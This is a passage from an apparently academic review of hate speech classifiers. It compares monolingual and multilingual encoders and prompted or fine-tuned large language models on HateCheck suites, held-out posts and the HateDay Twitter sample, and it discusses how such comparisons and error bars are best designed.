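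In Spanish, where 41.5% of the tweets are hateful, the difference between the test set's share of hateful posts and MHC's has a small effect on the score. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 13% of harmless ones would score 0.84 with the Spanish share and 0.80 with MHC's. RoBERTuito's score fell much further, from 0.84 to 0.64.

The share changes by the same amount for all the setups in a language, but the change affects some more than others. The next table compares the first classifier with one that flags posts more readily.

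| Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Macro F1, 12.3% hateful | Macro F1, 70% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The two classifiers tie on the first test and differ by 0.11 on the second. They might be the same model with different cutoffs for calling a post hateful. Dynabench has a high share of hateful posts, so it could help XLM-T on MHC partly by making it more likely to flag posts. Kennedy's sample had almost the same share and didn't have this effect at 2,000 tweets, so the cutoff is unlikely to be the main explanation. Publishing the shares of hateful posts caught and harmless posts flagged for each setup would settle the question.

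### Could a monolingual model use English labels too?

Röttger and colleagues argue that only multilingual models can gain from English data. This is a good practical reason to compare a monolingual encoder with XLM-T plus English data, because someone building an Italian classifier wants to know which available option works best, whatever causes the difference.

But a developer can also translate the English posts automatically and fine-tune a monolingual encoder on the translations. Neither the original study nor the rerun tried this with hate speech. In the closest experiment, Goldzycher and colleagues first fine-tuned the monolingual encoders on XNLI, whose Arabic, Hindi and Spanish training pairs are machine translations from English. This improved the encoders' results on MHC but not on held-out tweets.

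So translated English data can improve a monolingual encoder outside its own dataset, even when that data is labeled for a different task. But the translations may not account for all of the improvement, because this method also recasts hate speech detection as a sentence-pair task.

Machine translation probably makes hate speech data less useful. Many insults have no literal equivalent, and Dynabench's perturbations may depend on small changes in wording that a translation could lose. Röttger and colleagues discuss the same two earlier studies of machine translation for hate speech detection in both of their papers, describing the results as "some benefits" in one and "limited improvements" in the other.

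Fine-tuning XLM-T on the original English has a related weakness, because English posts don't contain Italian slurs either. One could test whether the extra English data explains the gap by translating the same 20,000 Dynabench entries into Italian and fine-tuning both UmBERTo and XLM-T on them. If UmBERTo caught up on MHC, its weakness there would come from its labelled data rather than its pretraining. The experiment would still depend on a multilingual system, the translator, but only to prepare the data.

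### Authorship

Research on other tasks also suggests that the labelled data matter more than the pretraining languages. In *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025) trained models to recognise authors by their style. Given one document, the model ranks many others by similarity and succeeds if another document by the same author is in the top eight.

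Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the large version of XLM-R on documents in 36 languages and another on only the English documents. The multilingual version succeeded about three percentage points more often on kinds of English text that neither model had seen in English during fine-tuning, but did about one point worse on familiar kinds. They conclude that training on several languages encourages a model to learn features of style that don't depend on the type of text.

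Their detailed results suggest a simpler explanation. All their non-English documents came from Wikipedia, including its talk and user pages. So the multilingual model had already seen three of the seven "unseen" kinds of text, though in other languages.

| English text | Seen in other languages? | English-only success rate | Multilingual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages | yes | 19.0% | 24.0% |
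| Wikipedia user talk pages | yes | 19.5% | 26.5% |
| Wikipedia user pages | yes | 32.0% | 33.8% |
| Book reviews | no | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Blog posts | no | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| Comments on online news | no | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| Recipes | no | 2.3% | 2.9% |

The average gain, weighted by the number of authors tested, is 5.1 points on the three kinds of Wikipedia page and 0.2 on the other four. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from training on similar pages in other languages. Dynabench has a similar effect on MHC, where the extra training data also resemble the test data.

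The study also separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of labeled data more directly than the five-language study did. For eight languages, the researchers also fine-tuned a monolingual encoder. When fine-tuned only on Italian data, UmBERTo succeeded 52.6% of the time and XLM-R 49.9%. XLM-R overtook UmBERTo, reaching 53.6%, only when it was fine-tuned on all the languages together.

When both models were trained only on the language being tested, the monolingual encoder beat XLM-R in five of the eight languages. When XLM-R was trained on all the languages, it beat the monolingual encoder in six. The extra labels again accounted for much of the difference, although these tests used the same kinds of text as the training data, so they don't measure generalisation to new material.

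### Word senses

In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) studied a task in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "date" has different meanings in "a date last night" and "this date on my calendar". They fine-tuned multilingual models on one language or on many and tested whether the ability carried over to other languages.

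Training on many languages at first seemed to help on some tests, but the multilingual training set had about 122,000 examples, while the English one had 15,000. When the researchers cut every set to 8,750 examples, XLM-R's accuracy after multilingual training fell by 2.7% to 5.0%, depending on the test. After English training, accuracy fell by at most 1.5% and rose slightly on Hindi.

This comparison favours English somewhat because the English set lost a much smaller share of its examples. In a fairer test, the researchers kept the size at 8,750 examples and removed the test language from the multilingual training data, so both models faced an unfamiliar language. The English-trained model scored higher on all six test sets in German, French, Hindi and Chinese, by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

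Training on one foreign language isn't always so effective. After the cut, training on French did worse than training on English on five of these six sets. The two were nearly equal on the sixth, a French set from the same collection as most of the French training examples. Goworek and Dubossarsky suspect that the English examples are of higher quality. A good English dataset can apparently be more useful than a mixture of languages, much as Dynabench was more useful than the other English datasets on MHC. But all the models in their study were pretrained on multiple languages, so they didn't test whether monolingual encoders overfit more.

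### Memorising words

The best support for a link between monolingual training and memorisation comes from *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021). The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical features such as gender and tense from mBERT's vectors. They trained one probe per language on 800 sentences, and a multilingual probe on the combined sentences of six languages.

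A probe that has memorised particular words should do much worse on new ones. In Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish, this drop in performance tended to be smaller for the multilingual probe than for the monolingual one. The drop was about equal for the two probes in Afrikaans and generally larger for the multilingual probe in Spanish.

The researchers also gave each word random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. The multilingual probe generally had a larger gap between its scores on real and random labels than the monolingual probes did, another sign that it relied less on memorisation. But it scored slightly lower overall and lost some distinctions that vary between languages. For nominative case in Spanish, its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.96 for the Spanish probe.

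Shapiro and colleagues kept mBERT fixed under every probe, so the differences between probes can't come from monolingual or multilingual pretraining. The multilingual probe also had several times as many training words as any other. The new words in their test came from the same collections as the training sentences, so the test measures memorisation, not reliance on features specific to one dataset.

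## Do large generative models generalise better than fine-tuned encoders?

Fine-tuning can teach an encoder any patterns that predict the labels in one dataset, even if they don't hold elsewhere. Prompting a large generative model avoids most of this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction, such as "Is the following comment hateful?", adds the comment and reads the model's answer. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting when the instruction also includes a handful of labelled examples.

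A model prompted with ten examples can hardly learn from them to associate the word "ferry" with hate, but it also can't learn much about how the annotators separated hate from rudeness. It might therefore do worse than a fine-tuned encoder on held-out posts and better on other material.

### Eight languages and two tests

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, compared the two approaches on eight datasets, the same ones as in their retrieval study except for the German one. They prompted four multilingual generative models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Aya-101 and BloomZ) and fine-tuned two multilingual encoders (XLM-T and mDeBERTa) on each dataset. After setting aside a test set and 500 posts for validation, they trained the encoders on the remaining posts, which were 2,450 tweets in Spanish and 5,600 in Italian.

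The researchers tried 14 prompts without examples. Some contained only the question, while others defined hate speech, told the model to act as a moderator or told it to translate the post into English first. The few-shot prompts added one, three or five training examples of each class.

The table gives macro F1 out of 100. The few-shot columns show the best combination of model and prompt for each language. Multilingual HateCheck (MHC) has no Turkish part.

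| Language | Held-out, XLM-T | Held-out, mDeBERTa | Held-out, few-shot | MHC, XLM-T | MHC, mDeBERTa | MHC, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8 | 81.5 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 86.5 |
| Portuguese | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Italian | 78.8 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 87.1 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 51.3 | 55.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 66.6 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 25.5 | 23.9 | 71.9 |
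| French | 51.4 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 86.1 |
| German | 79.2 | 80.4 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Turkish | 88.3 | 92.7 | 81.8 | – | – | – |

On held-out posts, the encoders score much higher than the best prompts in Spanish and Turkish, and the best prompts come within four points of them in the other languages. On MHC, the best prompts score higher than the encoders in every language, by between 15 and 59 points.

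Both encoders are multilingual, and they collapse on MHC just as the monolingual ones did. In Hindi, Arabic and French, they score little more than the 23 points that a program would get by never flagging anything. XLM-T's scores are also within five points of those in the five-language study at 2,000 tweets, so the pattern has now appeared in three separate sets of experiments. Multilingual pretraining alone doesn't prevent the collapse.

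German is the exception, with drops of only six to nine points. The German dataset, like Dynabench, contains posts meant to fool classifiers. This is further evidence that the labelled data matter more than the encoder.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-T on smaller samples. On held-out posts, it matched the best prompts with 100 to 200 training examples in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting matched or beat it even with 2,000 examples.

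### How much depends on the prompt?

The few-shot scores overstate how well prompting works, because each is the highest from up to 60 combinations of model and prompt, picked using the test results. Someone working in a new language wouldn't know in advance which wording to use, and the choice matters a great deal. On the Spanish part of MHC, Llama scored 86.4 with the plain question but 25.2 when the prompt asked whether a statement about hate speech followed from the post.

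A fairer comparison uses the same model and prompt for every language. The next table shows Llama's average scores over the seven languages in MHC for each of two zero-shot prompts.

| Setup | Held-out | MHC |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-T, fine-tuned | 70.6 | 46.2 |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 69.4 | 46.1 |
| Few-shot, best combination for each language | 67.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama, told to classify the comment | 53.8 | 76.8 |
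| Llama, asked the plain question | 37.6 | 68.1 |

With the classification prompt, Llama beats both encoders on MHC in all seven languages but loses to both on all eight held-out sets. Its advantage on MHC is therefore not just due to picking the best prompt. The near-tie on held-out posts is largely due to picking the best prompt and to the help from examples.

### A readiness to flag

Llama's average of 37.6 on held-out posts is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that it labels far too many posts as hateful. This lowers its score on MHC much less, since 70% of the cases there are hateful.

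A model that catches 95% of hateful texts but also flags 75% of harmless ones would have a macro F1 of 0.33 on the Hindi tweets, few of which are hateful, and 0.60 on MHC. Llama's scores in Hindi with the classification prompt are similar, at 0.32 and 0.65. Most of its apparent improvement from the tweets to MHC could therefore come from the different share of hateful texts. With the plain question, Llama scores 0.41 in Hindi and 0.43 in Arabic on MHC, about the same as a program that flags everything.

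This explanation does not hold for the Spanish data. A model that catches 92% of hateful texts and flags 22% of harmless ones would score 0.85 on MHC and 0.84 on the Spanish tweets. With the classification prompt, Llama scored 0.84 on MHC and 0.63 on the tweets, so it did agree less with the labels on the tweets.

### Had the models already seen the test?

MHC has been public since 2022, and the English suite it is based on for longer, so the huge collections of web pages used to train generative models may include the test cases. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) distinguishes between contamination with the test texts alone and contamination with both texts and labels, which is more serious. XLM-T may have the first problem too, since its pretraining tweets could include some of the held-out ones.

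It is difficult to check whether a model has already seen the test data when developers don't disclose their training data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that methods that use a model's probabilities to detect memorised text often give weak signals for modern models. It also warns that partial memorisation, or exposure to text with a similar structure, can raise scores even if the model doesn't generalise.

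Simple memorisation of MHC's labels seems unlikely to explain the results, though. It should have made the scores less sensitive to wording and raised them in Hindi and Arabic too. The held-out datasets were also public before the models came out, yet the models did worse on them.

OpenAI's o3 scored highly on the newer Southeast Asian suite, which is somewhat reassuring. But Ng and colleagues translated that suite's templates from the English HateCheck, so the new cases have the same structure as the English ones.

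### Do held-out labels reward local conventions?

A prompted model can also lose points on held-out posts because it applies a different definition of hate speech from the one the annotators used. For instance, a model that flags an attack on gay people would be marked wrong under the narrow definition used for the Italian labels, even though most definitions would count the attack as hate speech.

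If conventions matter, a few labelled examples should help. In German, they raised Llama's best held-out score from 50 to 78. In Spanish they added six points, but in French they lowered its best score by four.

Edman and colleagues provide better evidence. They combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related abuse, with about 650,000 examples, and rewrote every label as an answer to a question. They then fine-tuned Qwen3, a generative model with 4 billion parameters, on the whole collection and tested the resulting model, HIPPO, on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. To measure performance on an unfamiliar dataset, they trained nine more versions, each without a different one of those nine datasets.

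Some tasks, such as sorting sexist posts into fine categories, have no counterpart in the other 35 datasets, so a version of the model that was not trained on them is at an unfair disadvantage. The second column below leaves out the six tasks that Edman and colleagues mark as wholly or partly lacking a counterpart.

| Version of the model | All 17 tasks | 11 tasks with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
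| Before fine-tuning | 50.4 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuned without the tested dataset | 56.4 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuned on all 36 datasets | 70.3 | 70.2 |

On the 11 tasks, a little over half of the gain remains when the model is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The rest depends on training examples from the tested dataset, even though most of the other 35 datasets cover similar material. HIPPO generalises, but part of its high score comes from having learned how each dataset's annotators labelled.

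The largest drop is on HatEval, where the score on one pair of questions falls from 80.0 to 29.3 without HatEval's own training data. One question is whether a post targets someone. Under HatEval's guidelines, only individuals count as targets, while in other datasets groups count too, so a model could understand a post perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

HIPPO's average of 70.3 is also well above the 55.3 of OpenAI's GPT5-mini, which Edman and colleagues only prompted. It is slightly above the 68.5 of the best published systems, many of which are encoders. Edman and colleagues write that such generalisation is impossible for BERT-style specialists, but their experiments don't establish this because they didn't train an encoder on the same 36 datasets. The variety of the labelled data may matter more than the type of model.

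### What fine-tuning does to a generative model

On the non-English versions of HateCheck, the full English training lowered HIPPO's scores below those of the untuned model, with the worst results in Arabic and Hindi. HIPPO remained almost perfect on harmless sentences but missed many hateful ones, especially those with slurs, which differ from language to language. A lighter version, trained on 1,000 examples per dataset, generally did better than the untuned model. As with the Arabic tweets in the five-language study, more labelled data made the model worse at a task outside that data.

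Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Ng and colleagues fine-tuned their nine open models, scores on the functional suites rose in 51 of the 72 combinations of model and language. The largest fall was 12 points, in Mandarin, and no model fell nearly as far as the encoders did in Hindi and Arabic. The most likely reasons are the models' size and the more balanced labels, since half the examples in most of the training sets were hateful. Ng and colleagues didn't include encoders, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of label balance.

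Fine-tuned generative models still do best on familiar data. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on hate speech datasets in 14 languages. On held-out posts, it beat every model they only prompted, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the version trained on English scored 78 on French posts, while the version trained on French scored 94. The version trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic posts, while the version trained on Arabic scored 91. Each language had its own dataset, so these drops reflect differences in platform and annotators as well as language.

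### Tweets from an ordinary day

The models that Ghorbanpour and colleagues prompted were small even for 2025. They also had to answer yes or no immediately, even when the prompt told them to think step by step, so the study provides little evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, on more realistic material. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, only 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a great many harmless ones. The ready-made classifiers in the study, including Google's Perspective, had much the same trade-off.

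This task is far harder than MHC because hate speech is rare. If a classifier caught 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, 98% of its flags would be correct on MHC, but only about 5% would be correct on the tweets from that day.

Many of the false alarms from the ready-made classifiers were tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted hate without endorsing it, a distinction that MHC also tests. All the models did particularly badly in non-European languages.

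Tonneau and colleagues found that the classifiers were still useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. By these figures, roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no for each tweet, so the researchers couldn't use it to rank tweets in the same way.

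Large generative models therefore have a clear advantage on functional suites, but this study found none on a representative sample of posts. The evidence comes from only one model and one set of instructions, and later models may do better.

### Language-specific generative models

All the generative models in the hate speech studies above are multilingual. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes monolingual ones, including Goldfish, a family of comparably trained models for 350 languages, and larger projects such as Minerva for Italian and Bielik for Polish. The evidence on these monolingual models comes from other tasks.

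In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) made a well-controlled comparison of monolingual and multilingual models. They further trained small English models (180 million or 572 million parameters) on either one of 12 languages or all 12 together. Each language had the same amount of text in both cases. They measured whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and how well it predicted sentences and paragraphs compared with an English model.

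The monolingual models were usually better at grammar and at predicting single sentences. On whole paragraphs, the larger multilingual models often did better in languages with little training text. Northern Sámi, which had 75 million tokens compared with 64 billion for Swedish, benefited most consistently from multilingual training. These results agree with the earlier pretraining experiments, in which other languages helped mainly where text was scarce.

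Glocker and colleagues also compared their models with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, general multilingual models that cover well over 100 languages. Their models did better in eight of 13 languages, even against versions with 22 times as many parameters. They attribute this to the general models covering so many languages. But the amount of training text could also matter, since Google hasn't published Gemma's mix of languages, and Glocker and colleagues trained their models on the smaller languages' text up to six times. Their multilingual models trained on 12 languages also did well, so the advantage comes from concentrating on a few languages, not necessarily just one.

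Further training on a region's languages doesn't guarantee better hate speech detection. Ng and colleagues tested Seagem, a model adapted to Southeast Asia, without fine-tuning, and it scored below the general-purpose Gemma in six of eight languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It scored higher only in Tamil and Singapore English. They nevertheless suggest that the regional training helped Seagem.

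The languages of the labelled data matter too. When Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on all 14 languages, its held-out score rose from 90 to 95 in Spanish but fell from 80 to 64 in Persian and from 78 to 62 in Malay. Persian and Malay had fewer labelled posts than most of the others, but giving every language the same number recovered only three points in Persian and one in Malay. They got better results by training on smaller groups of languages, chosen for how well the languages had helped one another, with gains of up to six points and no losses. They chose the groups using scores on the same test sets, so these gains may be somewhat too high.

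## How should a monolingual and a multilingual model be compared?

A developer who only wants the best available classifier can test the candidates as they are. A researcher has to hold everything else constant to find out whether pretraining on many languages causes a difference. The five-language study helps a developer choose a classifier, but it doesn't establish whether multilingual pretraining improves performance, because the multilingual models that did well on Multilingual HateCheck (MHC) also had extra labelled data.

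### What to match

Size affects how much a model learns, so the two models should have the same number of parameters in the layers that process text. Their total parameter counts can differ, since most of a multilingual model's extra parameters represent vocabulary from other languages.

Pretraining text can be matched by the amount in the target language or by the total amount. Suppose a Portuguese model learns from 50 billion tokens of Portuguese. A multilingual model could learn from the same 50 billion plus 150 billion in other languages, or from 50 billion in total, of which perhaps a quarter are Portuguese. Training on the larger mix tests whether adding other languages helps or harms, but it takes four times as much computation. Training on the smaller mix tests how best to use a fixed amount of computation. The type of text should match too, because a model trained on millions of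 tweets has an advantage in classifying tweets.

Both models' tokenizers should handle the target language equally well, since changing the tokenizer alone can move a score by several points. Researchers who train their own models can give both the same word pieces for that language.

Both models also need the same labelled posts and the same development set. Bokaei and colleagues applied this principle across languages by limiting each training set to about 9,000 posts, so that English, with 360,000 labelled posts, wouldn't look easier just because it had more data. Persian had only 2,060 training posts and Korean 3,065, so comparisons with those languages still mix the effect of the language with the effect of having less data.

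### Four cells

Extra labelled data needs a design of its own. Researchers can fine-tune each encoder with and without the extra posts, which gives four cells:

| | Target-language labels only | Extra labelled posts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual encoder | A | B (English posts, translated) |
| Multilingual encoder | C | D (the same posts in English) |

The next table gives invented macro F1 scores on a test from outside the training dataset. The scores for A and D don't change from row to row, so someone who ran only those two would always see a gap of 0.20 and could not tell the four situations apart.

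| A | B | C | D | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | The extra labels account for the whole gap |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Multilingual pretraining helps by itself |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 | The multilingual encoder gains more from the extra labels, or translation damaged them |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.70 | The monolingual encoder is better, and only D's extra labels hide this |

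Röttger and colleagues reported three of the four scores. In Italian, with 2,000 tweets and Dynabench as the extra data, A was 0.48, C was 0.51 and D was 0.75. These scores make the second row unlikely, but without B, the other three rows all remain possible. A claim about overfitting also needs the same four scores on held-out posts, to show how far each one drops.

A fifth run can resolve the ambiguity in the third row. If the multilingual encoder scores as well on the translated posts as on the English originals, the translation is good enough, and the monolingual encoder's low score must have another cause.

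Native speakers should check a sample of the translated posts and their labels, because translation can introduce errors. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) tested GPT models on hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people and found that machine translation loses meaning that matters for detecting such speech. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that an automatic judge rated 6.7% of harmful English prompts as benign after translation. Some of these changes are the judge's mistakes, since its ratings matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts.

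Annotators can avoid the problem by writing the extra data in the target language, so both encoders train on the same posts. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German dataset of 10,996 examples designed to fool classifiers. Training on it raised scores by 18 to 20 percentage points, both on its own test examples and on HateCheck.

### Several tests

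Each kind of test misses something that another can catch.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts | Whether the model learned the annotators' labels | Dependence on features of that dataset |
| Another dataset in the same language | Dependence on one dataset's topics or authors | The cause of a low score, if the two datasets define hate differently |
| Functional suite | Particular errors, such as flagging negated hate | How often those errors occur in real posts |
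| Random sample of real posts | False alarms and the workload for reviewers | Small differences, because few of the posts are hateful |

The second dataset should ideally be more recent than the training data. Röttger's (2023) thesis, *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, found that models tend to do better on posts from the past than on posts from the future. A held-out set from the same months as the training posts can't show this decline.

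### A day on Twitter

*HateDay* uses a random sample of real posts, drawn from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After retweets were removed, the sample included 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mostly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the 240,000 tweets. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

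The classifiers were scored by average precision. Each classifier's scores rank the posts from most to least likely to be hateful. For each hateful post, one calculates the share of posts from the top of the list down to and including that post that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a list contains two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

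Across all the models, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the day's tweets. The researchers conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real performance. But a random ranking would score roughly the share of posts that are hateful, which is about 70% on HateCheck and under 1% on the tweets, so much of the drop reflects how rare hate speech is in the tweets. Moderators do have to deal with that rarity, but the three averages don't measure the same skill on a common scale, so it is safer to compare models on the same test.

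| Language | Classifier | Academic datasets | HateCheck | One day's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Trained on Dynabench | 55.3 | 98.7 | 4.2 ± 2.2 |
| English | Based on BERTweet | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 ± 3.9 |
| German | Trained on the German posts meant to fool classifiers | 64.3 | 97.2 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| German | Google's Perspective | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |
| Indonesian | Best open classifier | 90.2 | – | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
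| Indonesian | Google's Perspective | 65.5 | – | 11.1 ± 5.9 |

The Dynabench classifier had the highest HateCheck score of any model in any language, but it came third among the five open English models on real tweets. In German, the classifier trained on deliberately difficult posts did best on all three tests. A model with a near-perfect HateCheck score can therefore do either well or poorly on real posts compared with other models.

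The Indonesian classifier scored 90.2 on academic data, perhaps because it had been trained on some of the test posts. The researchers merged all the available datasets for each language, probably including the one used to train this classifier.

*HateDay* is difficult partly because its definition of hate speech includes attacks on political groups, which MHC's definition doesn't cover. These attacks make up 66% of the hateful tweets in German. Across the 12 languages and countries, models did better where academic datasets concentrated on the same targets as real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. A company should therefore label its sample according to its own rules, because a sample labelled under different rules would measure how well a model follows those rules instead.

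The ± figures are 95% intervals, and they are wide because each sample contains so few hateful tweets. The Indonesian sample, for example, has only about 60 (0.3% of 20,000). At the average rate of 0.7%, collecting 200 hateful tweets would require labelling about 29,000 tweets. Hate may be even rarer on other platforms. Röttger cites Meta's figure that hate speech made up 0.02% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2022, although this is a share of views, not posts.

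The prompted models were also at a disadvantage. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Each tweet could therefore get only one of four scores, which is too few to rank 20,000 tweets well. This makes the finding that trained classifiers beat prompted models less secure than the comparisons among trained classifiers.

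### What a functional suite cannot show

Röttger and colleagues, who developed MHC, write that it finds specific weaknesses, not general strengths, and should accompany tests on real posts. A model that fails the negation cases clearly has a problem with negation, but one that passes has only handled some short sentences, most of them built from templates, and may still fail on a long, sarcastic reply.

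The suite also leaves out a post's context, such as images and the message it replies to. In *HateDay*, many of the neutral tweets that models ranked as most hateful were replies that might have been hateful in context. Because 70% of MHC's cases are hateful, a model can also raise its overall score by flagging more cases as hateful. Reporting accuracy separately for hateful and harmless cases, and for each functional test, would reveal this.

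Scores in different languages aren't directly comparable, because the writers adapted the cases rather than translating them literally. XLM-T scores 71.5 in Mandarin and 59.4 in Arabic, but some of the gap may come from harder Arabic cases.

Newer suites extend the method to languages that MHC doesn't cover. *SGHateCheck* (2024) adapts it to Singapore, using language models to translate and paraphrase the templates. Ng and colleagues had local experts use national laws to help choose the protected groups for their Southeast Asian suite. They added people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand. These choices make the suite more relevant locally, but about two thirds of the cases are still hateful. None of the cases deliberately mix languages, although many people in the region do so online.

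Ng and colleagues also kept only the cases that three native speakers labelled unanimously. This makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous cases, which *HateDay* found to be especially common among the hateful tweets that models missed.

Language models could produce more varied test cases cheaply, but the results so far are mixed. Ng and colleagues had a model write new cases and asked native speakers to check 100 per language. The average score for whether a case tested the intended ability was only 0.47 out of 1 in Indonesian and 0.70 in Thai, the highest of the four languages. Such cases can add variety, but they are a poor basis for diagnosing particular weaknesses.

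### Allowing for chance

Two fine-tuning runs of the same encoder can generalise very differently, as McCoy and colleagues found with BERT, so each encoder should be fine-tuned several times. Pretraining also involves chance. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in starting weights and the order of the training text, so that researchers could check whether a finding holds for BERT's training method or only for one copy of the model.

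A recent experiment suggests that this can matter a lot. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In every fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had nearly the same pretraining loss. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning usually made much less difference.

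The task is artificial and the models are tiny, so the range may be narrower for real encoders. Still, a comparison of one monolingual and one multilingual encoder could partly reflect luck in pretraining. Few groups can afford to pretrain each encoder several times, and those that can't should limit their conclusions to the models they tested.

Running a model repeatedly on the same questions shows how much its answers vary between runs, but not how much its score depends on which questions the test contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of uncertainty prediction noise and data noise. For example, Bokaei and colleagues report a Korean score of 75 with a standard deviation of 0.7 over five runs, on a test set of only 300 posts. If the score were an accuracy, the choice of posts alone would add a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300), or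 2.5 points.

Testing both models on the same posts reduces this uncertainty, because they tend to find the same posts hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual posts. Suppose two models classify 2,000 tweets with accuracies of 80% and 82%. Their standard errors are 0.89 and 0.86 points. If one ignores the correlation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With r = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the lead is statistically significant.

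Macro F1 is not an average over posts, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers can instead draw thousands of random samples from the test posts, with replacement, and recalculate the difference in macro F1 between the two models each time. The middle 95% of these differences forms the interval.

Standard errors on template-based suites should also be estimated by resampling whole templates instead of single sentences, because sentences from the same template are nearly identical. In MHC, one template usually produces seven sentences. If a model treated all seven alike every time, the true standard error for one language would be about 2.5 times the one calculated as if the sentences were independent. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test, which has a similar structure, tripled after allowing for groups of questions about the same passage.

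### Choosing the model before the final test

Trying many settings and reporting the best also inflates a score. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many BERT runs scored substantially higher than a single run could be expected to. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above average. Both models should therefore get the same number of attempts.

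Researchers also need a rule for picking the final version of a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that a method for generalising to new data is incomplete without one. Choosing with the outside test relies on information that researchers wouldn't have in practice. The paper recommends labelling such results as "oracle" selection and limiting access to the test data. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensor data, also warns that such selection makes results too optimistic.

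According to *Don't Use English Dev* (2020), choosing a version of a multilingual model by its English accuracy is close to choosing at random when the target is another language. It is better to use a small set of target-language posts that come from neither the training dataset nor any of the final tests. Researchers can use these posts to choose the model version and the cutoff for calling a post hateful before running the outside tests.

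### A choice between two Spanish classifiers

*HateDay* includes a comparison of a monolingual and a multilingual system, and the result depends on the test. The monolingual system is a Spanish hate speech classifier based on RoBERTuito, and the multilingual one is Google's Perspective. The table gives their average precision in 2024.

| Classifier | Academic datasets | HateCheck | One day's tweets |
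|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTuito | 72.6 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 8.2 ± 1.6 |
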